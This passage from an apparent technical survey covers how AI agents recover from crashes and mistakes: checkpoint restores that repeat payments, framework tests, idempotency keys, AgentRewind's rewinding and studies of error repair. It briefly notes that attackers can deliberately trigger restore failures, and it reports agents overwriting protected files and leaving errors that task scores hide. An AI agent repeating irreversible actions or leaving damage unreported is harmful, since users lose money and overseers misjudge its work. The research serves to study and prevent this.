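Other experiments support keeping the records. In the puzzle tests of Zhang and colleagues, an agent that received the original worked solutions solved 76.6% of the puzzles, compared with 43.2% for one whose model kept rewriting its lessons. GPT-5.4 could solve a set of 19 puzzles without any memory. After ten rounds of updating its lessons one puzzle at a time, it solved only 52.6% of them, even though it had been given the correct answers. When it wrote the lessons from all 19 of the same solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, so the repeated rewriting caused the drop.

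A stored trajectory includes the agent's mistakes, and an agent that uses it as an example may repeat them. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) measured this with an agent for driving tasks. A version that stored correct trajectories instead of the agent's own performed better from the start. Anti-Persistence is vulnerable to the same problem, because it would still have stored the trajectory with the useless date conversion.

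A record can also go out of date. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents had to use information from earlier tasks in the same conversation. When that information was still valid, they succeeded at least 97% of the time. After something relevant had changed, success fell to 46% with one earlier task and 26% with ten.

A record may also be too specific to help. *Structurally Aligned Subtask-Level Memory for Software Engineering Agents* (2026) found that raw trajectories added only 1.2 percentage points to a success rate of 52.2%, less than lessons did, because file paths and other details interfered. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) describes an agent that crashed its program by copying commands from a different kind of task, but succeeded with a general lesson.

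Careful inference can work well. In *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model compares several attempts at the same task before it writes a lesson, so it can see which decision separated success from failure. It also merges overlapping lessons and adds the conditions under which each applies. With GPT-5.6 Sol, this raised the share of software issues solved from 81.5% to 88.5%. Accumulating lessons without merging them eventually did worse than having no memory. Comparing attempts would probably have exposed the error in the UTC lesson, but an agent doing real work seldom repeats the same job several times.

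Lee and colleagues keep both lessons and trajectories, and link each lesson to the trajectory it came from. They prompt the agent to open the trajectory when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run. Across eight sets of tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with lessons alone and 90.2 with lessons linked to their trajectories. Agents opened a linked trajectory in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones.

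Lessons alone helped a good deal there, which seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, but the two studies produced their lessons differently. Lee and colleagues' software wrote all its lessons once, from trajectories that agents had produced without any memory, so no lesson could influence a later one, whereas in the ten-round experiments it could. Stored lessons may be fairly safe as long as new lessons aren't drawn from trajectories that earlier ones shaped, though nobody has compared the two arrangements directly.

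For an agent that learns continuously, linking each lesson to the trajectory it came from seems a better default than deleting every inference. In the invoice example, the link would lead to a trajectory in which the tests still failed after the conversion and passed only after the agent changed the comparison.

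## A payment made twice: restoring a checkpoint when the world has moved on

An agent checks a $500 invoice and asks a user to approve the payment. The user approves, the bank transfers the money, and the agent tries to look up the receipt. The lookup fails and the run stops. The harness restores the latest checkpoint, saved just after the approval, and the agent sends the payment again, so the supplier receives $1,000 in total.

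Unlike an agent that follows a false note or a wrong lesson, this one restarted from an accurate record. The user had approved the payment, and when the harness saved the checkpoint, the agent had not yet made it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, produced this double payment in LangGraph, a framework in which developers arrange an agent's work as a series of steps. LangGraph saves a checkpoint between steps, and here the payment and the receipt lookup belonged to the same step. If the second lookup succeeds, the saved state and the bank's records develop like this:

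| Event | Latest checkpoint | Bank's records |
|---|---|---|
| User approves | Approved, not paid | No payment |
| Agent pays | Approved, not paid | One payment |
| Receipt lookup fails | Approved, not paid | One payment |
| Harness restores the checkpoint | Approved, not paid | One payment |
| Agent pays again | Approved, not paid | Two payments |
| Receipt lookup succeeds | Paid, with one receipt | Two payments |

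At the end, the agent's records show one approval, one payment and one receipt, so someone who read only those records would see nothing wrong. The payment is an external effect, a change the agent makes outside its recovery boundary, so restoring a checkpoint doesn't reverse it.

Putting the payment and the lookup in separate steps would help, because LangGraph would then save a checkpoint as soon as the payment step finished. But the process could still crash after the bank moved the money and before LangGraph saved that checkpoint.

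### What five frameworks restore

Wu and colleagues examined 12 checkpoint systems and tested five of them. Their recovery boundaries differ a good deal:

| Framework | What a checkpoint contains | When the software saves one |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results and pending steps | Between steps |
| CrewAI | Task progress, outputs and the agents' memory | By default, when a task finishes |
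| Hermes | Project files | Before file edits and commands it recognises as destructive |
| Cline | Project files, linked to a point in the task history | After file edits and shell commands |
| E2B | A sandbox's files, memory and running programs | When the developer's code requests it |

Hermes skips files larger than 10 MB, and when it restores older files, it removes only the latest turn of the conversation. Cline lets the user restore the files, the task history or both, much as Claude Code does. E2B covers everything inside the sandbox, but not the conversation of an agent that runs outside it.

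Wu and colleagues describe what any such system restores with a simple model. Let K be the set of parts that a checkpoint covers, c the time when the software saved it, and r the time of the restore. The agent then continues from this combination:

(parts in K as they were at c; other parts as they happen to be; the outside world at r)

In the invoice example, K includes the approval but not the bank. A broader checkpoint adds parts to K, but the outside world stays at r however large K becomes. Chandy and Lamport's algorithm needs every part of the system to cooperate, and a bank doesn't take part in an agent's snapshot.

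### Five ways a correct restore can fail

In each of the five failures that Wu and colleagues identify, the software restores exactly what it saved, but the restored state doesn't fit with everything else.

A checkpoint may leave out something the agent needs. Suppose an agent corrects the date on a wedding invitation and records that it has checked the text. The checkpoint includes that record but not the invitation file. After a crash, the harness recreates the file from the original template, and the agent, relying on its record, sends the invitation with the old date. Wu and colleagues call this incomplete internal state.

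State is inconsistent when the software has saved all the parts but restores them from different moments. For example, an agent fixes a formula in a household budget and confirms that the totals are right. The user then restores the old spreadsheet but keeps the conversation. The agent still has its confirmation, but the spreadsheet has the old formula again.

The outside world may also have changed since the checkpoint. Wu and colleagues give the example of an agent that saves a list of employees who should receive confidential documents. If one of them leaves the company before a restore, the restored agent uses the old list and still sends that person documents. Even ordinary words can cause this problem, because "now" refers to a different time after a restore. They counted 1,357 such references in their test runs, including "now" 222 times and "current state" 178 times. An agent that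 stored a date or a version number instead would avoid some of these errors.

A restarted agent may also make different choices than it did before the crash. Suppose an agent checks 20 random pages of a 200-page brochure before sending it to the printer. It finds a serious mistake, but the run crashes before it records the result. After the restart, it checks 20 other pages, finds nothing wrong and sends the brochure to print. Both checks were reasonable, but the restart gave the agent a second chance to miss the mistake.

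The double payment is an example of the last failure, an unrecorded external effect. This failure doesn't always make the agent repeat an action. The agent might book a restaurant table, lose the confirmation in a crash, and then choose another restaurant. The first booking still exists, but the agent has no record of it, so it won't cancel it.

Someone who understands how a framework restores its state can also cause these failures on purpose. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this on three of the five frameworks.

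### How often restores fail

To measure how common the failures are, the researchers ran 347 tasks in each framework, 1,735 runs in all. Most involved working in a command line, and the rest included databases and a simulated household. For each run, they restored a randomly chosen checkpoint and looked for differences that could change the task's outcome. These are the shares of runs with each failure:

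| Framework | Missing state | Inconsistent state | Changed world | Different choices | Unrecorded effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86.5% | 0% | 28.5% | 65.7% | 4.9% |
| CrewAI | 94.5% | 0% | 0% | 79.5% | 2.0% |
| Hermes | 73.2% | 69.2% | 12.7% | 63.4% | 3.2% |
| Cline | 81.8% | 71.8% | 0% | 79.3% | 1.2% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 15.9% | 50.4% | 0.3% |
| All | 67.2% | 28.2% | 11.4% | 67.7% | 2.3% |

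E2B's full snapshots prevented missing and inconsistent state, because they capture a sandbox's files and memory together, but they did not prevent the other three failures. LangGraph and CrewAI also had no inconsistent state, since each saves all the state it manages at one moment. Hermes and Cline protect more by saving files, but then the files and the conversation may no longer match.

Many of the hazards counted in these figures would do no harm. An agent that chooses differently after a restart, for example, may do equally good work. The researchers replayed each run three times to look for different choices. If one divergent replay was enough to count, the chance of divergence in a single restart would be lower than 67.7%, though at least 31% on average. The frameworks also save checkpoints at different times, so the table does not rank them by safety.

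The 2.3% for unrecorded effects is low mainly because most of the tasks changed local files, databases or simulated environments that no outside service depended on. An agent that pays invoices all day would run this risk far more often. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected reports of repeated or leftover actions from 12 agent frameworks and coding tools, including resent emails in CrewAI and repeated charges in the automation tool n8n. These reports can't be used to estimate a rate, but they show that the problem occurs outside experiments.

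### Acting first or recording first

Recording the payment earlier would have created a different risk. If the agent had marked the invoice "paid" before paying it, a crash between the two steps would have left the supplier unpaid, and the restarted agent would have moved on to the next invoice.

Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 small workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources. They interrupted each workflow between the action and the record, then restored the latest checkpoint. Ninety workflows failed when the agent acted first, and 93 failed when it recorded first. Changing the order only replaces one kind of mistake with another. Because the researchers caused every interruption, the results don't measure how often crashes happen at that moment.

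A database avoids this problem because it controls both its log and its data. The harness controls its own checkpoint but not the bank's records, so it can't save both in one operation.

### Asking the bank before paying again

What the harness can safely record in advance is that it is about to pay. That remains true whatever happens next, and after a crash it gives the harness a reason to ask the bank what happened. The request should also carry an idempotency key, an identifier that allows the receiving service to recognise a repeat and carry out the request only once. With both, the invoice payment could work like this:

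1. After the user approves, ordinary software creates the key "invoice-1042-payment-1". It saves the key in a checkpoint with the recipient, the amount and the status "sending".
2. The harness sends the payment with the key. The bank transfers $500 and stores the result under that key.
3. The receipt lookup fails, and the harness restores the checkpoint. The status "sending" means that the payment may or may not have gone through.
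4. The harness asks the bank about the key. The bank reports a completed payment, so the harness records it and the agent tries the receipt again.
5. If the bank had no such payment, the harness would resend the saved request with the same key.

Comparing one's own records with the service's in this way is called reconciliation. The key is still necessary because the original request may only be delayed. The bank could correctly report that it has no such payment, then receive the request a second later. If the harness has already resent the request with the same key, the bank pays once, whichever copy arrives first. The query is useful too, because an agent may restart days later, after the service has discarded the key. If the bank can't give a definite answer, the harness should wait or ask a person.

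This only works if the retry carries the original key. Zheng and colleagues tested what happens when the model generates the key itself, using Claude Code with a Qwen model and a simulated bank that detected repeated transaction references. In all ten trials with a restore, the model generated a new reference and the bank made a second transfer. There were no duplicate transfers in ten trials without a restore.

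Setting the model to always choose its most likely next token doesn't guarantee that it will write the same request again, because rounding errors on graphics processors can vary between runs. Computing the key from the text of the request isn't reliable either, because the agent might write "Invoice 1042" the first time and "Payment for invoice 1042" after the restart, which would produce two different keys.

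Software should therefore create the key from the job, save both the key and the request before the first attempt, and resend that saved request on a retry instead of having the model write it again. The key must also identify the individual payment. If it were just "invoice-1042", the bank might mistake a second instalment for a repeat of the first.

Some services don't accept a key. For an email, the harness could search the sent folder before sending again. If it can't check, asking the user is slower but safer than guessing.

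### What frameworks promise when they resume

Developers might expect a framework to handle some of this for them. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, defines six properties that they should be able to rely on:

- Execution continues from the last saved state.
- Each external effect happens at most once, unless someone deliberately starts a new branch.
- If someone returns to an earlier question and gives a new answer, the new branch uses that answer.
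- The framework refuses to save invalid data.
- An approval counts only once.
- The same saved state always leads to the same decision about what to skip and what to run again.

Khan tested five frameworks, and each behaved differently. Most of the tests used simple programs in place of language models, so that any repeated action had to come from the framework.

LangGraph didn't repeat finished work after pausing for a person's answer, but it did after a crash. Khan killed the process just after it had saved a finished task's result, then started a new process, and the task ran again. According to LangGraph's documentation, it saves these results so that successful steps don't have to run twice. A developer who tested only the pause would wrongly conclude that the workflow was safe.

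According to CrewAI's documentation, a restored run resumes "without re-running completed work". In Khan's test, one step finished and the next one failed. After the restore, CrewAI ran the finished step again. Because it had rebuilt its state from the beginning, the final total was correct, and the repeat appeared only in Khan's separate record of effects. If that step had charged a credit card, the customer would have paid twice while CrewAI's state looked fine.

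The pydantic-graph framework repeated nothing after a crash in the middle of a step, but only because it couldn't load its own checkpoint and never restarted. Khan's contract therefore separately requires that the work eventually finishes.

One approval can also trigger the same action many times. If a user's "approve" reaches several LangGraph processes that share a database, each can act before any has marked the approval as used. With 16 processes, the approved action ran 16 times in each of ten trials. The risk lasts as long as the approved step is running, so a slow call to a bank leaves more time for a second click to repeat the action.

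When someone returned to a question and changed their answer, LangGraph reused the old one. This happened in all 80 runs that Khan did with two Claude models.

Khan proves that no framework can correctly handle both a duplicate message and a new request if the two look the same. Suppose "approve" arrives a second time. The software should do nothing if the network delivered the same click twice, but act if the user wants a second run. Software that acts with probability p handles the new request correctly with probability p and the duplicate correctly with probability 1 − p. These add up to 1, so it is wrong at least half the time in at least one of the two cases. The request therefore needs a mark that distinguishes a duplicate from a new instruction, as an idempotency key does for a payment.

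Khan also wrote a repair called REMIT, which sits between LangGraph and the database that stores its checkpoints. It rejects invalid data and makes a new branch use the new answer. An optional setting lets only one process claim an approval and stops the others before they do anything. With this setting on, the approved action happened once in each of ten trials. Khan leaves it off by default because LangGraph reads a checkpoint the same way to display a run as to resume it, so someone who only looked at a paused run could use up the approval.

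REMIT controls the framework but not the bank. For cases where the bank pays but its confirmation never arrives, Khan recommends an idempotency key.

Khan ran the same kind of workflow on DBOS, an engine that stores the result of each step and reuses it after a crash. DBOS passed every test but took 2.9 to 5 times as long as LangGraph's checkpoints to process an approval. A delay of a fraction of a second probably matters much less than avoiding a duplicate payment. DBOS still relies on the developer to supply keys for outside services, so it isn't a complete solution either.

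### Restoring the whole sandbox with Crab

An agent that works on a computer also depends on running programs and installed packages, and neither a conversation log nor a copy of the project folder will bring those back. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Crab*, measured how much this matters. They took tasks that agents had already solved, replayed the recorded actions and crashed each run once at a random point. These are the shares of tasks that still ended correctly:

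| What the system restored | Claude Code, command-line tasks | iFlow, command-line tasks | SWE-agent, code repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| Conversation and files | 28% | 42% | 100% |
| Sandbox state, using Crab | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Restoring files was enough for code repair because the result was a set of edits, but the command-line tasks often needed a server or another program to keep running.

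Saving the whole sandbox after every action would also work, but it is slow when many agents share a machine. With 96 sandboxes, it made Claude Code's tasks take up to 3.78 times as long. Crab saves only what has changed. The command alone isn't enough to determine this, since running a script might start a server or change nothing, so Crab monitors the operating system for lasting changes to files, programs and memory. Between 70% and 87% of turns needed no checkpoint. Crab saves mostly while the agent waits for the model, and tasks took at most 1.9% longer than in runs without a crash.

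When the agent runs inside the sandbox, Crab may restore an older copy of the agent alongside newer files. For example, if the agent had written "a" to a file and then added "b", an older copy that repeated the second action would leave "abb" in the file. To prevent this, Crab keeps the model's earlier replies and uses them to bring the agent up to date without running the actions again.

The replayed agents couldn't notice a problem and fix it. In a smaller test with 50 tasks, agents using a live model sometimes repaired the damage and sometimes made it worse. Restoring only the conversation worked in 28% of cases, compared with 6% in replay, but restoring both the conversation and files worked in 34%, compared with 48%.

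Crab can restore the sandbox but not outside services. If a sandbox dies during a command, Crab restores it and runs the command again. This is safe for file edits, because the restored files date from before the command. But if the command had already paid an invoice, running it again could pay the invoice twice. Crab does repeat the exact command, so any idempotency key written into it would stay the same, whereas a model rewriting the command might generate a new key.

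Even a perfect restore helps only if the agent's state was the problem. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to analyse 95 failed runs. Claude judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs, but that in 56 the fault lay in a plan or policy the agent would have followed again. The choice of checkpoint and what the agent does next therefore matter too.

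### Checking or undoing actions at the tool

ACRFence, the remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose, would sit between the agent and its tools and log actions that can't be reversed. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new request with that log. It would check details such as the recipient and the amount, and ignore differences in reference numbers and times. If the agent requested the same invoice payment again, ACRFence would return the bank's recorded answer without paying again. If the recipient had changed, it would block the request until someone explicitly started a new branch.

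It would also warn the agent about approvals it has already used. A restored checkpoint can contain a single-use approval that the agent used after the checkpoint was saved. In a small test, a service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it again both times, while a service that kept a list of used approvals rejected it.

The researchers had not yet built ACRFence when they described it, and the comparison could be difficult because two $500 payments to the same supplier may be a repeat or may settle two real invoices. A crash could also come after the payment but before ACRFence had logged the bank's answer, leaving it with no answer to return. A saved key and a query to the bank handle both cases better. ACRFence seems more useful as a backup for tools where nobody has set up keys, since it wouldn't need to be configured separately for each one.

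*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead undoes the external effect. Its system sends each request to an outside service through a proxy, which records how to reverse it. So far this works only for databases. Before a request changes a row, the proxy saves the old values, and it records which rows the request adds. To roll back, the system reverses the changes from newest to oldest and then restores the agent's sandbox. It leaves the conversation in place and tells the agent about the rollback and how earlier attempts ended, so the agent doesn't assume its old changes still exist.

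In tests on system and database administration, this added only 1% to 3% to task time. The guarantee holds only if nobody else is changing the same data. If a colleague had edited a row in the meantime, restoring its old values could erase the colleague's work.

Planarian rejects any request that it can't reverse, before the service carries it out. That would prevent a double payment, but it would also block the first payment. A developer could treat a refund as the reverse of a payment, but the supplier would still have received the money and might already have shipped the goods.

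## Choosing where to restart: AgentRewind and tests of recovery decisions

An agent's latest checkpoint may already contain its mistake. Suppose that at step 8 the invoice agent misreads which function handles the date range. It proposes a plan at step 10, starts editing at step 11 and sees the tests fail at step 24. Going back to the user's "go ahead" would remove the edits but keep the misreading. Someone has to choose how far back to go and what to tell the restarted agent, which otherwise has no record of the failed attempt.

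### How early runs go wrong

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the study of 95 failed runs mentioned earlier, suggests that mistakes often happen long before a run ends. Wang and colleagues found that the fault typically occurred about 18% of the way through. In 68 of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the end, but agents acted on it in only seven. Agents that noticed a problem usually retried or made a new plan. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief behind it, so the same problem came back in another form.

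Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, used experiments to find where failed runs went wrong. They restored a Qwen coding agent to many points in each of 47 failed runs and let it continue, about 331 times per run. The share of continuations that succeed from a point estimates the agent's chance of success there. In one run, successes fell from 9 in 32 to none in 32 when the agent searched for a file at step 6 and settled on the wrong class. In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest drop came at or before the agent's first edit. Restoring only the files would have changed nothing at that point, because the mistake was in the conversation.

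AI judges that read the transcripts were poor at finding the step where the chance of success fell most. Four OpenAI models gave 188 answers, and only seven named that step. The two newest judges also reported a mistake in eight of ten runs that had succeeded.

When Shen and colleagues used their measurements to decide when to abandon a run and start over, expected success rose from 44% to 57%. Restarting wherever a judge saw a mistake lowered expected success by 3 to 8 percentage points. The comparison somewhat favours the measurements, because it assumes that using them would never stop a run that was going to succeed. In 240 real restarts, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if it had carried on. The measurements require hundreds of trial continuations, which is impractical in ordinary use. In 30 of the 47 runs, the agent's chances of success declined over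 several steps, so there was no single mistake to find.

### How AgentRewind goes back

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, let the agent itself decide when to go back and how far. Their software sits between the agent and its tools and works like this:

1. It logs every model call and tool call. Around each call, it saves the project files in a separate git repository and puts the identifiers of those saved versions in the log entry. Each point in the conversation therefore has a matching copy of the files.
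2. The agent works as usual. If a check rejects its work, the agent receives the feedback and a request to decide whether to repair the current version or go back.
3. To go back, the agent asks for a list of up to 80 checkpoints. Each entry summarises a model output, the tool calls that followed and the files that changed.
4. The agent chooses one and writes a note for its restarted self, with things like ideas it has ruled out and other approaches to try.
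5. The software stops the agent and starts a new process. It restores the matching files and takes the earlier model outputs and tool results from the log, without calling the model or running the tools again.
6. It adds the new note to the context, along with the notes from any earlier rewinds, and the model continues from there.

The software reuses the recorded outputs, so the restarted agent has exactly the history saved in the checkpoint and doesn't resend emails it sent before that point. Recovery can undo changes only within the project folder, so an email sent after the checkpoint stays sent.

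In Claude Code, the user chooses where to restart. The rewind menu can also summarise everything after that point, according to Anthropic. This shortens the record of a failed attempt instead of removing it.

One test task for AgentRewind shows how much the restart point can matter. An agent using GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library for reading astronomical images and then catalogue a set of files. Six of the files were deliberately malformed, and the agent had to leave them unchanged. But it ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote all six with valid images.

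An agent that carried on after the same mistake tried to recreate the malformed files but couldn't match the originals, and it met 9 of the 10 requirements. An agent that started over after each failure got the originals back but lost its finished repairs, and it met 8 requirements after 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before it ran the catalogue program. It kept the repairs, had a note about what the setting had done, and met all 10 requirements.

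### What rewinding gained

Zhuang and colleagues built a benchmark called MettleBench, with 82 engineering tasks that each have between 5 and 12 requirements. The agent can't see the list. When it submits its work, an automatic check reports the first requirement that it hasn't met. The run ends in failure after five submissions in a row fail on the same requirement. These are the average success rates over three runs:

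| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Continue, with a safety model reviewing each action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Start over with a record of earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

With GPT-5.4 mini, AgentRewind's lead over starting over could be due to chance. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 command-line tasks, AgentRewind solved 83.1%, compared with 78.7% for continuing and 70.8% for starting over. Its lead over continuing was four tasks. The larger gain on MettleBench is probably due partly to the choice of tasks. Many involve ordinary operations that an agent's tools can't reverse, such as overwriting a source file, and going back helps most in those cases.

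The researchers also took 50 runs in which agents had continued and failed, and had agents try again from the same point. They told every agent that the run had failed repeatedly and asked for a different approach. Agents that could only continue completed 4 of the tasks, while agents that could rewind completed 15 but still failed in most runs.

### A rejected version, restored and repaired

MettleBench scores the final files, so it doesn't show whether an agent chose a suitable place to restart. Zhang and Liu argue that this choice needs its own test. In their example, a document has an approved version A and a newer, rejected version B. They would check whether the system chose a version it was allowed to use, whether it restored that version exactly, and whether the finished document is valid. If the system restores B exactly and the agent then repairs it, the first check fails and the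 other two pass.

The choice of restart point can matter even when the final document passes its check. Suppose a user approved version A of a safety report. In version B, the agent deleted a required citation and toned down a warning, but the automatic check looks only for the citation. If the agent restarts from B and puts the citation back, the report passes with a weaker warning that the user never approved. Restarting from A would keep the original warning.

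Zhang and Liu tested the distinction with 20 pairs of short documents. A model rewrote each approved version to break a requirement, for example by dropping a heading or a citation. The software saved both versions, then simulated a formatting tool that changed the file but timed out. One system restored the newest version, and the other restored the newest approved version. A model then repaired each restored document.

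| System | Chose the approved version | Restored it exactly | Final document valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the newest version | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Restore the newest approved version | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The first column follows from the rules that the researchers gave the two systems, so it isn't evidence of how well an agent would choose. The experiment does show that the restore can be exact and the final file valid even when the choice was bad. We can't tell whether the bad choice did any harm, because the checks only tested for an exact piece of text.

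An agent that has found a suitable version to restart from may still need to stop, because its approval has expired or because it doesn't know whether an earlier payment went through. Zhang and Liu built 18 cases that test this decision and ran each twice. The researchers again supplied the rules, and their system made the right decision in all 36 runs, continuing in 12 and stopping in 24. A system that always stopped would have been right in 24 runs without doing any work, so a fair test has to include cases where stopping is wrong.

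Starting from scratch avoids the rejected version but throws away good work. When an eight-step task failed at its last step, starting over took 16 step attempts in total, while restoring the checkpoint just before the failure took 9.

### Repairing a mistake without going back

Agents often have no checkpoint to return to and must repair damage with their ordinary tools. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (*SecondChance*, 2026) tested how well agents do this, using errors that agents had made on their own.

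Ten open-weight models first made 4,568 attempts at three kinds of task: customer service, sequences of requests that change an application's data, and errands in simulated phone apps. Software flagged 1,886 changes that departed from a reference solution, such as enabling roaming on the wrong phone line. The researchers chose among these by a fixed procedure that balanced the kinds of error and the sizes of the models, without looking at how well any agent recovered. Because an action that differs from the reference can still be valid, an AI scan marked doubtful cases and the researchers reviewed each one. For each of the 129 errors that remained, they saved the conversation and the state of the environment just after the mistake.

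Twelve models then continued from these points, with the mistake still in place, under four conditions for a total of 5,760 runs. In the first, the model received no help. In the second, it received the message "Note: an earlier action taken in this conversation was a mistake." The third message also identified the action. The fourth added what the action had changed, a tested way to undo it where one existed, and when to involve the user. A full recovery required the agent to correct the error and finish the task without damaging anything else. In customer service, it also had to tell the user about the mistake.

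| Information given | All models: error corrected | All models: full recovery | GPT-6.1 Sol: error corrected | GPT-6.1 Sol: full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 21% | 16% |
| There was a mistake | 2% | 2% | 21% | 15% |
| Which action it was | 2% | 2% | 27% | 16% |
| What it changed and how to repair it | 11% | 5% | 43% | 27% |

GPT-6.1 Sol was the best model but didn't attempt the phone apps. The rates are low partly because 15 of the errors were impossible to fix and the researchers knew of no fix for another 57. On errors with a demonstrated fix, GPT-6.1 Sol fully recovered 54% of the time with a repair plan. Ten of the twelve models were open-weight, several of them small, and GPT-6.1 Sol ran with low reasoning effort, so the averages are weak evidence about the strongest agents. But being told only that something was wrong barely helped even GPT-6.1 Sol, so knowing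 about an error seems to be a small part of fixing it.

Ordinary scores would have hidden many of these failures. In the phone apps, 40 of the 84 runs that completed the task left the original error in place, including some with a duplicate payment. In the tasks with sequences of requests, 13 of the 84 runs that corrected the error with the help of a plan later undid the correction.

Dokme and colleagues also followed 30 runs state by state. In nine of them, the error was impossible to repair as soon as the agent made it, because no available tool could reverse it. Returning to a checkpoint from just before the error could still have saved those runs, because the whole environment was simulated and software could restore it.

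### When stepping in makes things worse

Going back can harm a run that was about to succeed. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) used a small model to predict when an agent would fail. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the last action and let the agent try again, or kept the action and added a warning. The small model scored 0.94 at telling failing runs from successful ones, where chance is 0.5. Yet on questions that require facts from several articles, undoing actions cut the success rate of an agent using MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38%. With GLM-4.7, the rate stayed at 70%.

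The researchers account for such results with a simple formula:

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Here p is the share of runs that would fail without the intervention, r is the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d is the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins. In a pilot on simulated household tasks, p was 89%, r was 12% and d was 56%. Out of 100 runs, the intervention would rescue about 11 and ruin about 6. If the same agent failed only half the time, the intervention would rescue 6 and ruin 28. The intervention breaks even when p = d / (r + d), which is 82% in this case.

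Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, often when the agent already had the right answer. This makes interventions hard to time, because Shen and colleagues found that coding runs often go wrong early. AgentRewind's task was easier on MettleBench because the automatic check raised no false alarms, whereas an agent that relies on a judge's opinion will sometimes abandon good work.

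Results from live use can look much better. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that intervenes when coding agents misbehave. In a test covering 10,554 runs with interventions, it reports that agents recovered in 91% of runs with one intervention and 79% of those with several. But "recovered" means that the agent stopped misbehaving and made progress, and it may still have failed the user's task. The figures also don't count good runs that an intervention spoiled.

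### What to tell the restarted agent

An agent that goes back without any account of its failure is in the same position as before and may well make the same mistake. To see how much the account matters, Zhuang and colleagues removed one part of AgentRewind at a time, using GPT-5.4 on MettleBench:

| Files | Conversation | Note about the failed attempt | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restored | Restored | Yes | 87.8% |
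| Restored | Restored | No | 51.2% |
| Restored | Kept in full | Yes | 65.9% |
| Left as they were | Restored | Yes | 43.9% |

Rewinding without a note scored 51.2%, compared with 62.2% for never rewinding. The lower score may exaggerate the danger, because the researchers set the model to always choose its most likely next token, so the same context would usually lead to the same action. Keeping the full conversation scored 22 points lower than keeping only a note, but part of that gap may have come from the mismatch between the conversation and the restored files.

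*Why Retrying Fails* (2026) makes a mathematical case for clearing the context. Suppose a clean attempt succeeds with probability p₀, and an attempt with an earlier failure in its context succeeds with a lower probability p₁. The chance of success within three attempts is 1 − (1 − p₀)³ if each starts clean, and 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)² if the failures stay in the context. With the paper's values for a coding benchmark, p₀ = 0.761 and p₁ = 0.113, the chance is 99% with clean starts and 81% with the failures left in.

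But the formula assumes that every clean attempt has the same chance of success, even after earlier failures. A clean start doesn't help if the agent can't do the task. The Qwen agent in Shen and colleagues' experiments succeeded in 68% of its runs overall, yet it failed all eight attempts on 28 of 150 tasks. If its chance of success had been 68% on every task, eight failures in a row would almost never have occurred.

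Two experiments also show that clearing the context doesn't always help and isn't always needed. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), a fresh context changed how coding agents failed but didn't make them succeed more often. On each of four tasks, a new agent then received all the failed solutions, labelled as failures. None of these agents completed its task, though the closest passed 99 of 100 relevant tests. In *LEAF* (2026), agents using Claude Opus 5.5 to control robots kept their full history between attempts, including their reasoning, commands and camera images. They still recovered from 36 of 57 failed first attempts within two more tries.

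A short account can do harm if its explanation is wrong. Vasudev and colleagues replaced their standard warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model. This raised a Qwen model's success rate from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it achieved without interventions. However, MiniMax's rate fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. After a false alarm, the model had to explain a mistake it hadn't made, which may have led it to abandon a correct answer.

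Suppose again that time zones have nothing to do with the failing tests in the invoice task. The note "the time zone conversion was in the wrong place" would lead the restarted agent back to the false theory. A better note would be "converted the dates to UTC; the same two tests still failed", with the test output attached. The agent could then avoid repeating the conversion without assuming a cause.

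The wording of the notes matters more in AgentRewind because each restart receives all the earlier ones. If one contains a false diagnosis, the agent will read it again no matter how far back it restarts, much as Gemini's goals remained after each clearing of its context in the Pokémon game. Researchers could measure the risk by planting a false diagnosis in the notes of some runs and comparing those runs with runs whose notes contain only actions and results.
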